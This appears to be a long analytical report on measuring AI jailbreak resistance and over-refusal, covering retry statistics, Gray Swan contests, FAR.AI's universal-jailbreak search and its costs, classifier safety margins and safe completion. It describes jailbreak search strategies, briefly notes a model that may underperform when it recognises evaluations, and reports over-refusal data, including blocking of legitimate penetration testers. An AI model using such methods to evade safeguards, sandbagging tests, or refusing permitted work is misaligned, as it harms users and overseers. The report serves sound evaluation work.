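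A new model also needs its own measurements, because it can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw jailbreak resistance fall. Greater capability doesn't reliably improve resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, the speaker presents competition data in which more capable models were only slightly harder to break. He attributes the large gains to companies that invested in classifiers or extra training for robustness.

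### From one attempt to many

Gray Swan's two benchmarks give the chance of a break within one attempt, but a determined person will make more than one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For GPT-6.2 Astra on the biological benchmark, $p$ is 0.029. The formula gives $1-0.971^{10}$, or 25.5%, for ten attempts and 52.1% for 25 attempts. The table applies it to four of Gray Swan's results.

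| Model and benchmark | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13.2% | 29.7% | 75.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25.5% | 52.1% | 94.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, biological | 3.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47.3% | 79.8% | 99.8% |

Differences that look large at one attempt shrink as the number of attempts grows. By the same formula, a developer needs a break rate of about 0.05% per attempt to claim that the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is below 5%. Astra's biological figure is more than fifty times higher.

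Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. It overestimates when some requests are much easier to break than others. Suppose Astra's 2.9% came from one request in ten that breaks 29% of the time, while the other nine never break. Someone who picks a request at random and tries it ten times would succeed with probability $0.1 \times (1-0.71^{10})$, or 9.7%, instead of the formula's 25.5%. More attempts at that request would never raise the chance above 10%.

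The formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success when the attacker learns from each refusal, because the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. Bans have the opposite effect, because they reduce the number of attempts or make each one take more effort or money. The formula probably overstates the danger from someone who repeats the same few tricks, and it may badly understate the danger from a skilled jailbreaker.

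Gray Swan's November 2026 public contest provides a check on the formula. Entrants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, and 2.8% of all attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, nearly every entrant would have had at least one success, but only 1,179 of 4,508 did. Many entrants probably made only a few attempts, which would explain part of the gap, and differences in skill probably explain much of the rest. The contest counts every message as an attempt, so its 2.8% isn't comparable with the benchmark's 2.9%.

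One success may also be of little use to an attacker. If Anthropic is right that a novice weapon-maker needs dozens of good answers, one won't get the novice far. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it makes later successes likely, so a retry calculation can't replace a measure of how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

### What zero successes prove

Testers sometimes try many attacks and get no successes at all. This doesn't show that the break rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the result fails to rule out with 95% confidence:

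$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 1,000 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, an attacker has a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000. A low measured rate therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who can make as many attempts as the testers did.

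The bound also applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Timm and colleagues' 1,000 failed attacks on Claude Fable 5 suggest that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations their toolkit can produce would work. They don't bound the success rate of someone who invents a new technique or chooses combinations carefully. On Grok 4.5, the experts chose carefully and succeeded about twelve times as often as random choice did.

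The attempts must also be independent. Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 examples and blocked 99.7% of them, but it had made those examples by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. If one question is easy to block, its variants probably are too, so the test provides much less information than 10,000 unrelated attempts would. If Anthropic had blocked every example and each question counted as only one attempt, the bound would have been about 11%. The effective number of independent attempts is somewhere between 25 and 10,000, and a reader can't tell where from a report that gives only the number of examples.

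### How measurements go wrong

A fixed list of attacks is the easiest test to run and the quickest to become outdated. Developers can train on a public list, after which a good score may show only that the model recognises the listed attacks. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private for this reason. Anthropic's work on repairing classifiers shows how much training on similar attacks can help. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier ones. The break rate on the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date was sound because it tested the classifier on attacks that came after its training examples. But those attackers had not yet tried to break the repaired classifier, and the next group would adapt to it.

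Many lists also contain only single messages. According to Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), this is true of the widely used benchmarks HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM, which therefore understate the risk from people who persist. Cisco tested 15 models with both single messages and longer conversations, and it recommends a manual review of any model whose two break rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the flaw follows from the design of the tests.

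Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harm makes a model look less safe than it is, because an answer can comply and still be vague or wrong. Anthropic therefore scored the answers in its public challenge against a list of details and compared them with answers from a "helpful-only" model, which has no safeguards. Across the eight questions, successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points and the helpful-only model averaged 7.0. On one question the jailbreaks scored higher, 4.8 to 4.4, although Anthropic says the helpful-only score is consistently much higher. Participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so some could probably have extracted more.

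Anthropic then tested whether jailbroken answers help people. It asked 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to spend up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another also had a helpful-only model, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than both others, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search. The jailbreak got past the safeguards but seemed to make the model much less useful. With only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate gain, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks reduce a model's usefulness as much.

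A different mistake is to measure one system and make a claim about another. Testing a model without its classifiers understates how well the hosted product resists attack, while testing with them overstates protection against anyone who can reach the model without them, including the vetted customers whom Anthropic exempts. The GovAI report on common standards recommends a separate result for each major way a company offers a model. In its principles for assessing models, SecureBio commits to testing a version as close as possible to the released one, with its safeguards, and also asks developers for a version without safety filters or safety training. Testing the first version measures protection, and testing the second measures how much harm the model could help cause if protection fails.

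Anthropic acknowledges that its red-teaming evidence has this weakness. Red-teamers attacked earlier classifiers, and the released ones were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, so they could have been easier to beat. Anthropic therefore replayed stored attacks from its earlier bug bounty. The older system blocked 93.1% of them and the new one blocked 98.3%. That is encouraging, but the attacks were a fixed set designed against an early version of the classifiers.

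The model may also behave differently when tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that it did worse on some biological tests because it recognised the evaluation, whether or not it made a conscious choice, but results from several outside evaluators are mixed and inconclusive. If a model refuses more readily when it recognises a test, its measured break rate will be too low, and if it performs below its real ability, a claim of limited uplift will be too optimistic.

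Stopping the search early can make a weak safeguard look strong. In an early study of Anthropic's classifiers, 405 invited people spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, an average of about seven and a half hours each. None found one that extracted nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. In the later public challenge, four people got answers to all eight questions, and each of them needed at least 33 hours. The two exercises may have used different versions of the classifiers, but a search averaging under eight hours per person can't rule out a jailbreak that takes 33 hours to find.

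The average of 50 hours for those four successes has the opposite problem, because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed, including the 335 people who got past the first question but never finished. A fair estimate of the time needed would divide the hours that all participants spent by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which would give a much larger figure. But the most talented attacker may need less than 33 hours, because a larger contest might have attracted someone faster. A developer that promises "at least 33 hours" on this evidence is treating the fastest of four successes as a minimum for everyone.

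## Benign users and curious boundary-pushers

Most people who use a chatbot want nothing harmful, so it hardly matters whether they could get past a refusal. It matters more whether the model notices dangers they have missed and answers their other requests. Some users test the limits out of curiosity, and for these boundary-pushers the main question is how much harm would result if they got past a refusal.

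### What refusals protect

Some people ask for help with something without knowing it's dangerous. One person might want to combine two cleaning products because neither removed a stain, and another might want to double the dose of a painkiller because they're still in pain. Most of them will drop the idea once the model declines and explains why. They aren't attempting a jailbreak, so the protection fails only if the model doesn't recognise the danger.

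If someone who is thinking about suicide asks about methods, a curt refusal withholds the information but does nothing else to help them, so developers grade the whole reply, including whether it points the person to a crisis service. *Section 8*, a third party's notes on the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a 94% rate of appropriate responses in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. It attributes the gain to updated graders that check for crisis referrals. If Anthropic graded the two models differently, some of the gain may come from the change in grading.

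A fix can also fail to reach some users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models in some respects, and addressed this largely by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation. Companies that build apps on these models write their own system prompts, so their users may not benefit from the fix.

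Language models refuse harmless requests much more often than they answer dangerous ones, because harmless requests are far more common. If 100 of every million requests are dangerous, a filter that blocks 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones would block 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

### How testers measure over-refusal

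Tests for over-refusal need permitted requests that look dangerous, because almost any model will answer everyday requests. A typical example is a programmer asking how to "kill" a thread, which is a task running inside a program. Early benchmarks such as XSTest and OKTest used handwritten requests, and OR-Bench and PHTest generated theirs automatically.

These benchmarks were mostly separate from the tests of harmful requests, so a developer could score well on one at the expense of the other. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) combined the two. Experts wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and gave each a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a laboratory protocol for a nerve agent, and the harmless one asks for a protocol for aspirin. In another, the harmless prompt asks for an account of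 the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston, and the harmful one asks for a modern retelling that explains how the thieves defeat today's security systems.

For each harmful prompt, the experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain. A panel of language models voted on each question, and the votes produced a risk score from 0 to 100. The harmless prompts produced an over-refusal score on the same scale, and lower is better for both. Four of the 26 models illustrate the range of scores.

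| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

All four models are now obsolete, but their scores still show why both measures are needed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best risk score, while DeepSeek-R1 had the best over-refusal score. The tradeoff also varied between models. o1 refused about a quarter as many harmless prompts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its risk score was less than eight points higher. This suggests developers can improve on one measure without giving up as much on the other.

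The harmful and harmless prompts in each pair differ in wording as well as in danger, because red-teamers wrote the harmful ones to get past refusals, while the harmless ones are worded plainly. A model that refused anything elaborately worded would therefore seem to tell the two apart on this test, but it would also refuse a novelist's complicated, innocent request.

### The rates that developers report

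Anthropic reports far lower over-refusal rates for its 2025 Claude models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in the table. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives rates of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Claude Opus 4 on single harmless requests. The margins of error are 0.09 and 0.07 percentage points, so the difference isn't statistically meaningful. Distinguishing rates that close would take roughly 55,000 test requests per model. Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of the requests that broke the rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4.

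Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, refused 0.23% of harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on that model's system card, compares this with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The 0.13% differs from the 0.08% above but matches the rate Anthropic had published for Opus 4.1 without extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Comparisons across reports need matching settings, because extended thinking lowered over-refusal in Opus 4.1 and raised it in Opus 4.5.

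The commentary describes the 0.23% refusal rate as acceptable because the refusals cluster in sensitive areas such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. That is reassuring for most people, but the rate could be many times higher for someone who works against human trafficking.

Reports from 2026 describe similarly low rates. Mythos Preview refused 0.04% of harmless requests in child-safety tests, down from 0.67% for Opus 4.6, according to the notes in *Section 8*. On disordered eating, it refused 0.01%. Anthropic places Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest over-refusal rates. But in tests of cyber requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the company found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones.

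Outside testers reported very different results for Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers can block a request and pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

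These results are consistent with Anthropic's. Anthropic describes Fable 5's over-refusal rate as very low in areas such as user wellbeing and bias, whereas Vals AI asked about subjects that the classifiers cover. A single overall rate would hide the difference between a poet, who might never get a refusal, and a biologist, who got one on nearly every question.

Anthropic also says that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. This covers every trigger, justified or not, although the Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* presents it as the rate of blocked greetings. The figure can't be compared directly with Artificial Analysis's 8%, which is a share of tasks rather than sessions.

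### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some of these refusals are deliberate. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after a suspension, it published the four categories its cyber classifiers sort requests into.

| Category | What Anthropic intends | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block everything | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data |
| High-risk dual use | Block until it can limit access to people it trusts | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits |
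| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find |
| Benign use | Allow | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, teaching |

A classifier gives each request something like a score for danger, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. Anthropic sets this threshold below the point where it thinks harmful requests start, because some harmful requests score slightly lower than they should and would otherwise get through. A request therefore has to look very clearly safe to be allowed. The zone between the threshold and that point, which Anthropic calls the safety margin, contains low-risk and even benign requests that the company would prefer to allow.

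As an invented example, suppose a narrow margin blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones, while a wide margin blocks 99% and 5%. If 100 in every million requests are dangerous, the wide margin blocks four more dangerous requests per million and almost 40,000 more harmless ones. That could be justified if one of the four would have led to an attack on a hospital, but it could be a terrible choice if all four people could have found the answer elsewhere. The right width therefore depends on how much the model adds to what attackers already have.

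Anthropic made Fable 5's margin larger than those of its earlier models. It kept a wider margin for the later Fable 5.1, citing that model's greater cyber capabilities. The newer classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

A request's risk category also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but it wants to allow searches for flaws that many models can find, because defenders benefit from fixing them. The same request could therefore be high-risk this year and low-risk next year, even if Fable 5 doesn't change.

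Much of the harm from refusing benign users falls on penetration testers. Their work is legal, and companies pay for it, but Anthropic accepts that it differs from a crime in who does it and with whose permission, which can't be verified from a prompt. So Fable 5 blocks them along with the criminals. Under the strict definition, this isn't over-refusal, because Anthropic's current policy doesn't allow the request. A developer can thus lower its over-refusal rate by forbidding more kinds of requests, without answering any more questions. A report should therefore include the refusal rate for legitimate professionals in each field, whether or not the policy allows their requests.

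*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* argues that Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable 5 without strict classifiers, so a user whose requests go to Opus 4.8 about 5% of the time should compare that with getting Opus for everything. It adds that Anthropic should still work towards cutting that rate to 1% and then 0.1%. The argument seems right for a general user, since Opus 4.8 is good and the interruptions are rare. It is weaker for a biologist, who pays Fable's higher price and may get Opus's answers to nearly every work question.

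### Partial answers instead of flat refusals

Passing a request to a weaker model is one way to make a refusal less of a burden on the user. Another is to answer the safe part of the request. OpenAI calls this safe completion and has trained its models to do it since GPT-5 in 2025.

For the pyrotechnic question that o3 answered or refused depending on its wording, a safe completion can explain the general principles, warn about the main dangers and direct the asker to the manufacturer's manual or a licensed technician. It leaves out the figures someone would need to build a device. This answer is useful to a stage technician but gives someone with a worse purpose little more than they could find in a library. Rewording the request to sound innocent should also help that person less than it would with o3, because the limit applies to the content of the answer.

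Yuan and colleagues compared models trained in the two ways, both in OpenAI's products and in controlled experiments. Safe completion made the models more helpful, and also safer, particularly on dual-use requests. The mistakes that safe-completion models made also tended to be less severe. OpenAI tested its own models, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test, but the drop in severity makes sense. A model trained to hold back dangerous details may still withhold some of them when it wrongly trusts the asker, whereas a model that must either answer fully or refuse will give away everything.

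Partial answers also carry risks. A developer has to decide how much detail is too much, and the model can misjudge this when the request is sympathetic. Anthropic found that Opus 5's replies tend to be longer and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a risky activity such as drug use less dangerous. An attacker might also collect many acceptable partial answers and combine them.

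Partial answers also make measurement harder. A tester who only counts refusals will record a good partial answer as compliance if the prompt is harmful and as a success if it is harmless. Someone has to read the answer, or write questions like those in *FORTRESS* that a grader can apply to it.

### What a curious person's success costs

If a student gets a model to write a few offensive paragraphs to show friends, very little harm results, though the developer may be embarrassed if a screenshot spreads.

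Developers already treat some successful boundary-pushing as harmless. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompts, which the company publishes itself. Some goals in Gray Swan's contests are about as mild. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile of Gray Swan, mentions a challenge to make models print the full lyrics of "Hotel California".

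More dangerous subjects carry more risk, even when the student means no harm. If the student asks for a nerve agent recipe just to be outrageous and gets a working one, a friend or a thief could find it on the student's laptop and use it. A boundary-pusher may also post the method online, where people with harmful plans can copy it.

A developer can't see users' motives, so it can't be stricter with malicious users than with curious ones, but it can be stricter on some subjects than on others. Strict refusals on insults and rude stories would prevent very little harm and would annoy comedians, novelists and people quoting abuse they had received. Strict refusals on weapons affect fewer legitimate users and prevent much worse harm. With this approach, curious people will succeed fairly often on minor matters, and a developer that counts those successes as safety failures will probably end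 up refusing too much.

Some curious users turn out to be useful. The same Forbes profile describes a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard who began jailbreaking models because he sometimes found it funny to watch them fail. He later entered more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform and earned \$10,000. Anthropic runs a programme through which researchers like him can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

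### What Gray Swan's contest says about the curious

Nobody publishes a break rate for people who are merely curious. The closest large source is Gray Swan's Arena, a public platform where people compete to break models. In the Arena contest totals mentioned earlier, 1,179 of 4,508 entrants broke a model at least once, and 2.8% of all messages produced a break.

These totals are probably for Hazard Hunt, the contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, because Gray Swan prints them directly below its entry for that contest, although the entry lists 24 models and the totals list 26. The totals can't cover the Arena's whole history, which includes 147 models and 8.5 million conversations since September 2024.

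About 26% of entrants succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% therefore mostly measures how well a minority did, and the share of people who succeed is more useful for judging this tier. In Hazard Hunt, the break rate per attempt also varied by model, from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, which they aren't, a person who made 25 in an evening would have about a 7% chance of breaking the first model and a 95% chance of breaking the second.

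Red-teaming contestants resemble boundary-pushers in some ways. They don't plan to use the answers, they reach the models through an ordinary interface, and many have no technical training. Kahn (2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*) reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told him that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of practice.

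But contestants also want money. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan offered \$500 to each of the 20 people with the most jailbreaks and set aside \$10,000 to reward speed. It also split \$3,000 per model among those who broke it. One model was broken 1,723 times, which came to \$1.74 per break. A contestant with a working method has a reason to use it hundreds of times, which raises the break rate per attempt, while a curious user stops after one success. Prizes also attract experienced people and keep them trying for days. So 26% is probably too high an estimate of how many curious people would succeed at the same goals in an evening.

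Contest results can also overstate how many attempts a curious user needs. Organisers set the goals in a contest, but curious users choose their own and can settle for whatever the model refuses least reliably. For example, someone who only wants the chatbot to swear may need just one attempt.

Newer contests may resemble casual curiosity even less. Kahn reports that when the Arena opened in 2024, contestants could usually jailbreak even the better-defended models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust. A large contest in October 2026, with \$300,000 in prizes, concentrated on hiding instructions in material that AI agents read. This takes more technical skill than talking to a chatbot and has little to do with refusals. Fredrikson said the pool of people able and willing to attack frontier models had shrunk.

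### Long conversations

Refusals may also weaken when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

Refusals can weaken in long conversations, probably through an extension of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. At every turn the model continues the conversation so far, including its own replies. After two hours of sympathetic agreement, the most natural continuation is more agreement, and refusal training that consists mostly of short exchanges gives the model little practice at breaking that pattern. A long conversation can also approach a dangerous subject so gradually that no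 single message seems to warrant a refusal.

How a model behaves over a long conversation matters more to a lonely or distressed person than any jailbreak, because such people may talk to a chatbot for months. The evidence on current models is mixed. If the figures in *Section 8* reflect a real improvement, Anthropic's models got much better at multi-turn conversations about self-harm between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The Mythos 5 generation that followed did worse on the same subject, so a gain in one model isn't guaranteed to carry over to the next. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's behaviour over several turns was similar to Opus 4.8's, apart from the extra detail in harm-reduction contexts. A new multi-turn test on election integrity found fewer failed and borderline responses from Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8.

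Even multi-turn tests may be far shorter than the conversations that cause concern. A direct test would make the same request at the start of a conversation and after 10, 50 and 200 turns of ordinary chat, and report the refusal rate at each length. It should also include harmless requests, in case long conversations make the model refuse more instead of less. Cisco has compared single messages with longer conversations, but those conversations were attacks, and a test for benign users needs ordinary chat written by people who aren't trying to break anything.

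### What a developer can promise

A developer can promise benign users a low over-refusal rate in named fields, measured on the product they use. That means testing the model together with its classifiers, and counting requests that go to a weaker model separately from those the main model answers. The test requests should come from people who work in those fields, such as nurses or network administrators. If the product answers all 3,000 questions in a sample from nurses, the over-refusal rate for questions like those is probably below 0.1%. A developer that deliberately blocks a field should tell its professionals so before they pay.

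A developer can't promise that its model will notice every danger a user has missed or respond well to everyone in distress, but it can publish how often clinicians judge the model's replies appropriate. It can report this rate for each conversation length and each system prompt it controls, and repeat the test with every new model.

A developer can promise the public that few curious people will get seriously dangerous help in an evening, but it shouldn't promise that nobody will get a rude poem. A fair test would recruit ordinary users, pay them for their time rather than for each successful jailbreak, let them choose their own requests, and count how many people succeed. If none of 300 participants got dangerous help, the true share would probably be below 1%. That could still be up to 10,000 people among a million curious users, so the developer also needs to know how dangerous the worst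 answers would be.

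## Low-effort misusers: direct requests and public tricks

The case for refusal training is strongest against low-effort misusers, who ask for harmful help outright or paste in a few tricks from a forum. There are many of them, most don't persist, and they rely on attacks that developers can also look up.

Refusals can stop nearly all low-effort misusers even if they occasionally fail. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for help with a crime, and each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. If 8,000 people ask once, 1,500 ask five times and 500 ask 20 times, about 25 of them will get an answer, compared with 10,000 if the model never refused. The 500 most persistent people account for about ten of the 25, so the total depends heavily on how many people keep trying.

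Public tricks also become less effective over time because developers patch models against widely circulated prompts. For this reason, Timm and colleagues adapted the public jailbreaks in their July 2026 tests instead of copying them verbatim. Someone who pastes an old trick from a forum will probably do worse than the researchers did, though a new one may still work.

### Asking without a trick

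Timm and colleagues also tested direct requests, sending each of 360 prohibited requests to four models ten times to imitate a person who naively repeats a question until the model answers. They counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave usable harmful help. Half of the requests stated a harmful aim, and the other half were technical questions that stated no aim but asked for information with little legitimate use.

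| Model | Openly harmful requests answered | Technical requests answered | Attempts blocked before the model replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 180 | 1 of 180 | about 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 180 | 1 of 180 | about 20% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 of 180 | 15 of 180 | about 25% |

No model answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests, which suggests that each model would answer fewer than about 1.7% of similar requests within ten tries.

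Grok 4.5 did worse on the technical requests, and seven of its 15 answers were on radiological and nuclear subjects. When the researchers asked Grok to label the 360 requests as harmful or safe, it labelled all but one harmful or refused, so a failure to recognise the danger explains few of those answers. Writing technical requests like these takes training in the subject, and a low-effort misuser without it is more likely to write openly harmful ones.

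Fable 5's perfect score doesn't measure its refusal training, because Anthropic's system blocked every request before the model replied. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are a better measure. Outside biology, Google's system blocked none of the openly harmful requests beforehand, and the model gave no harmful answer in 1,440 attempts. Unless Google also screens replies as the model writes them, refusal training was almost the only safeguard, and it worked very well against these requests, although hundreds of jailbreaks succeeded against the same model.

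### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues built their jailbreaks from 67 techniques: 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions to it, 17 ways of changing its form, and six follow-up messages. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online communities, and they devised a few themselves. Combining the techniques gives more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

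Running 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half of a domain's eight requests, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

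| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above \$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above \$14,200 |

The two older models they tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks.

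The \$58 and \$278 are averages, which divide what the team spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be sure that it works, so Timm and colleagues made another estimate:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

In this estimate, the attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. Outside biology, the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak is \$102 to \$206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and \$307 to \$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

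The \$14,200 figure is a lower bound for an attacker who uses this toolkit. It is roughly 70 to 140 times the \$102 to \$206 for Grok 4.5, which is the fairest comparison because both come from the same more careful method. The ranking of the models never changed when Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their calculation.

FAR.AI's publicity overstates its results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that \$58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. The headline of the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", but GPT-5.6 Sol answered one cyber request without a jailbreak.

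### Random tricks and chosen ones

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's attacks were universal about 26 times as often as random ones, a larger advantage than on Grok 4.5. Yet the expert and the random search mostly found the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert did better by using a few techniques that reliably helped and leaving out others that added nothing or made an attack worse.

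A low-effort misuser who tries whatever a forum offers is closer to the random search. But if forum users report which tricks worked, they do some of the expert's selecting for everyone who reads the thread. Developers protecting against these misusers should therefore also consider the expert-chosen results, at least for techniques already discussed in public.

FAR.AI describes its headline prices as those for a low-effort attacker, and points out that anyone could find some of the building blocks with about 15 minutes of searching. But those prices cover only the model's usage fees for someone who already has the toolkit. Without the cheap screening step, the estimated cost for Grok 4.5 rises to between \$719 and \$954 per domain. So \$58 is too low a price for someone in this tier who wants a universal jailbreak. It may be too high for the many people who want one answer to one question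 and would accept a trick that works a third of the time.

### Why FAR.AI calls the result a floor

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds can reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues argue that any frontier developer can meet it with defences that competitors have already described and deployed. A model that fails the standard is therefore behind the state of the art, though passing doesn't guarantee security.

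The main reason is that they left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was explicit in a Cognitive Revolution interview, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that this was not the hardest possible test. The omission matters less for low-effort misusers than for skilled jailbreakers, although even a casual user may reword a refused request once or twice.

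The 75% threshold matters more for this tier. An attack that works on 70% of chemical weapons requests doesn't count as universal, and a model could pass the standard while several such attacks were public. Many people in this tier need only one good answer, and any of those attacks would probably get them one.

The automated graders raise the effective threshold further. Members of FAR.AI's red team read 600 replies and found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the graders miss the same share of every attack's successes, an attack that works on 90% of requests scores about 69% and fails to qualify. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

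In biology, the graders missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average. This weakens the finding that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no universal biological jailbreaks. The misses probably aren't spread evenly, though, since ten expert-chosen attacks did qualify in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Most biological requests to each newer model were also blocked before the model replied, which could explain the result without any grading error.

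Grading errors are less likely to explain the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no universal jailbreaks in any domain, including cyber, where the graders missed only 11.4%. People who read 200 randomly chosen replies from two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found no successful jailbreaks.

The researchers mostly ran the models at high reasoning settings, which tend to make jailbreaking harder, so someone using a faster setting might succeed more often. But their prices leave out the cost of account bans, which probably makes the models look weaker than they would to an ordinary user.

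### The same model with and without a jailbreak

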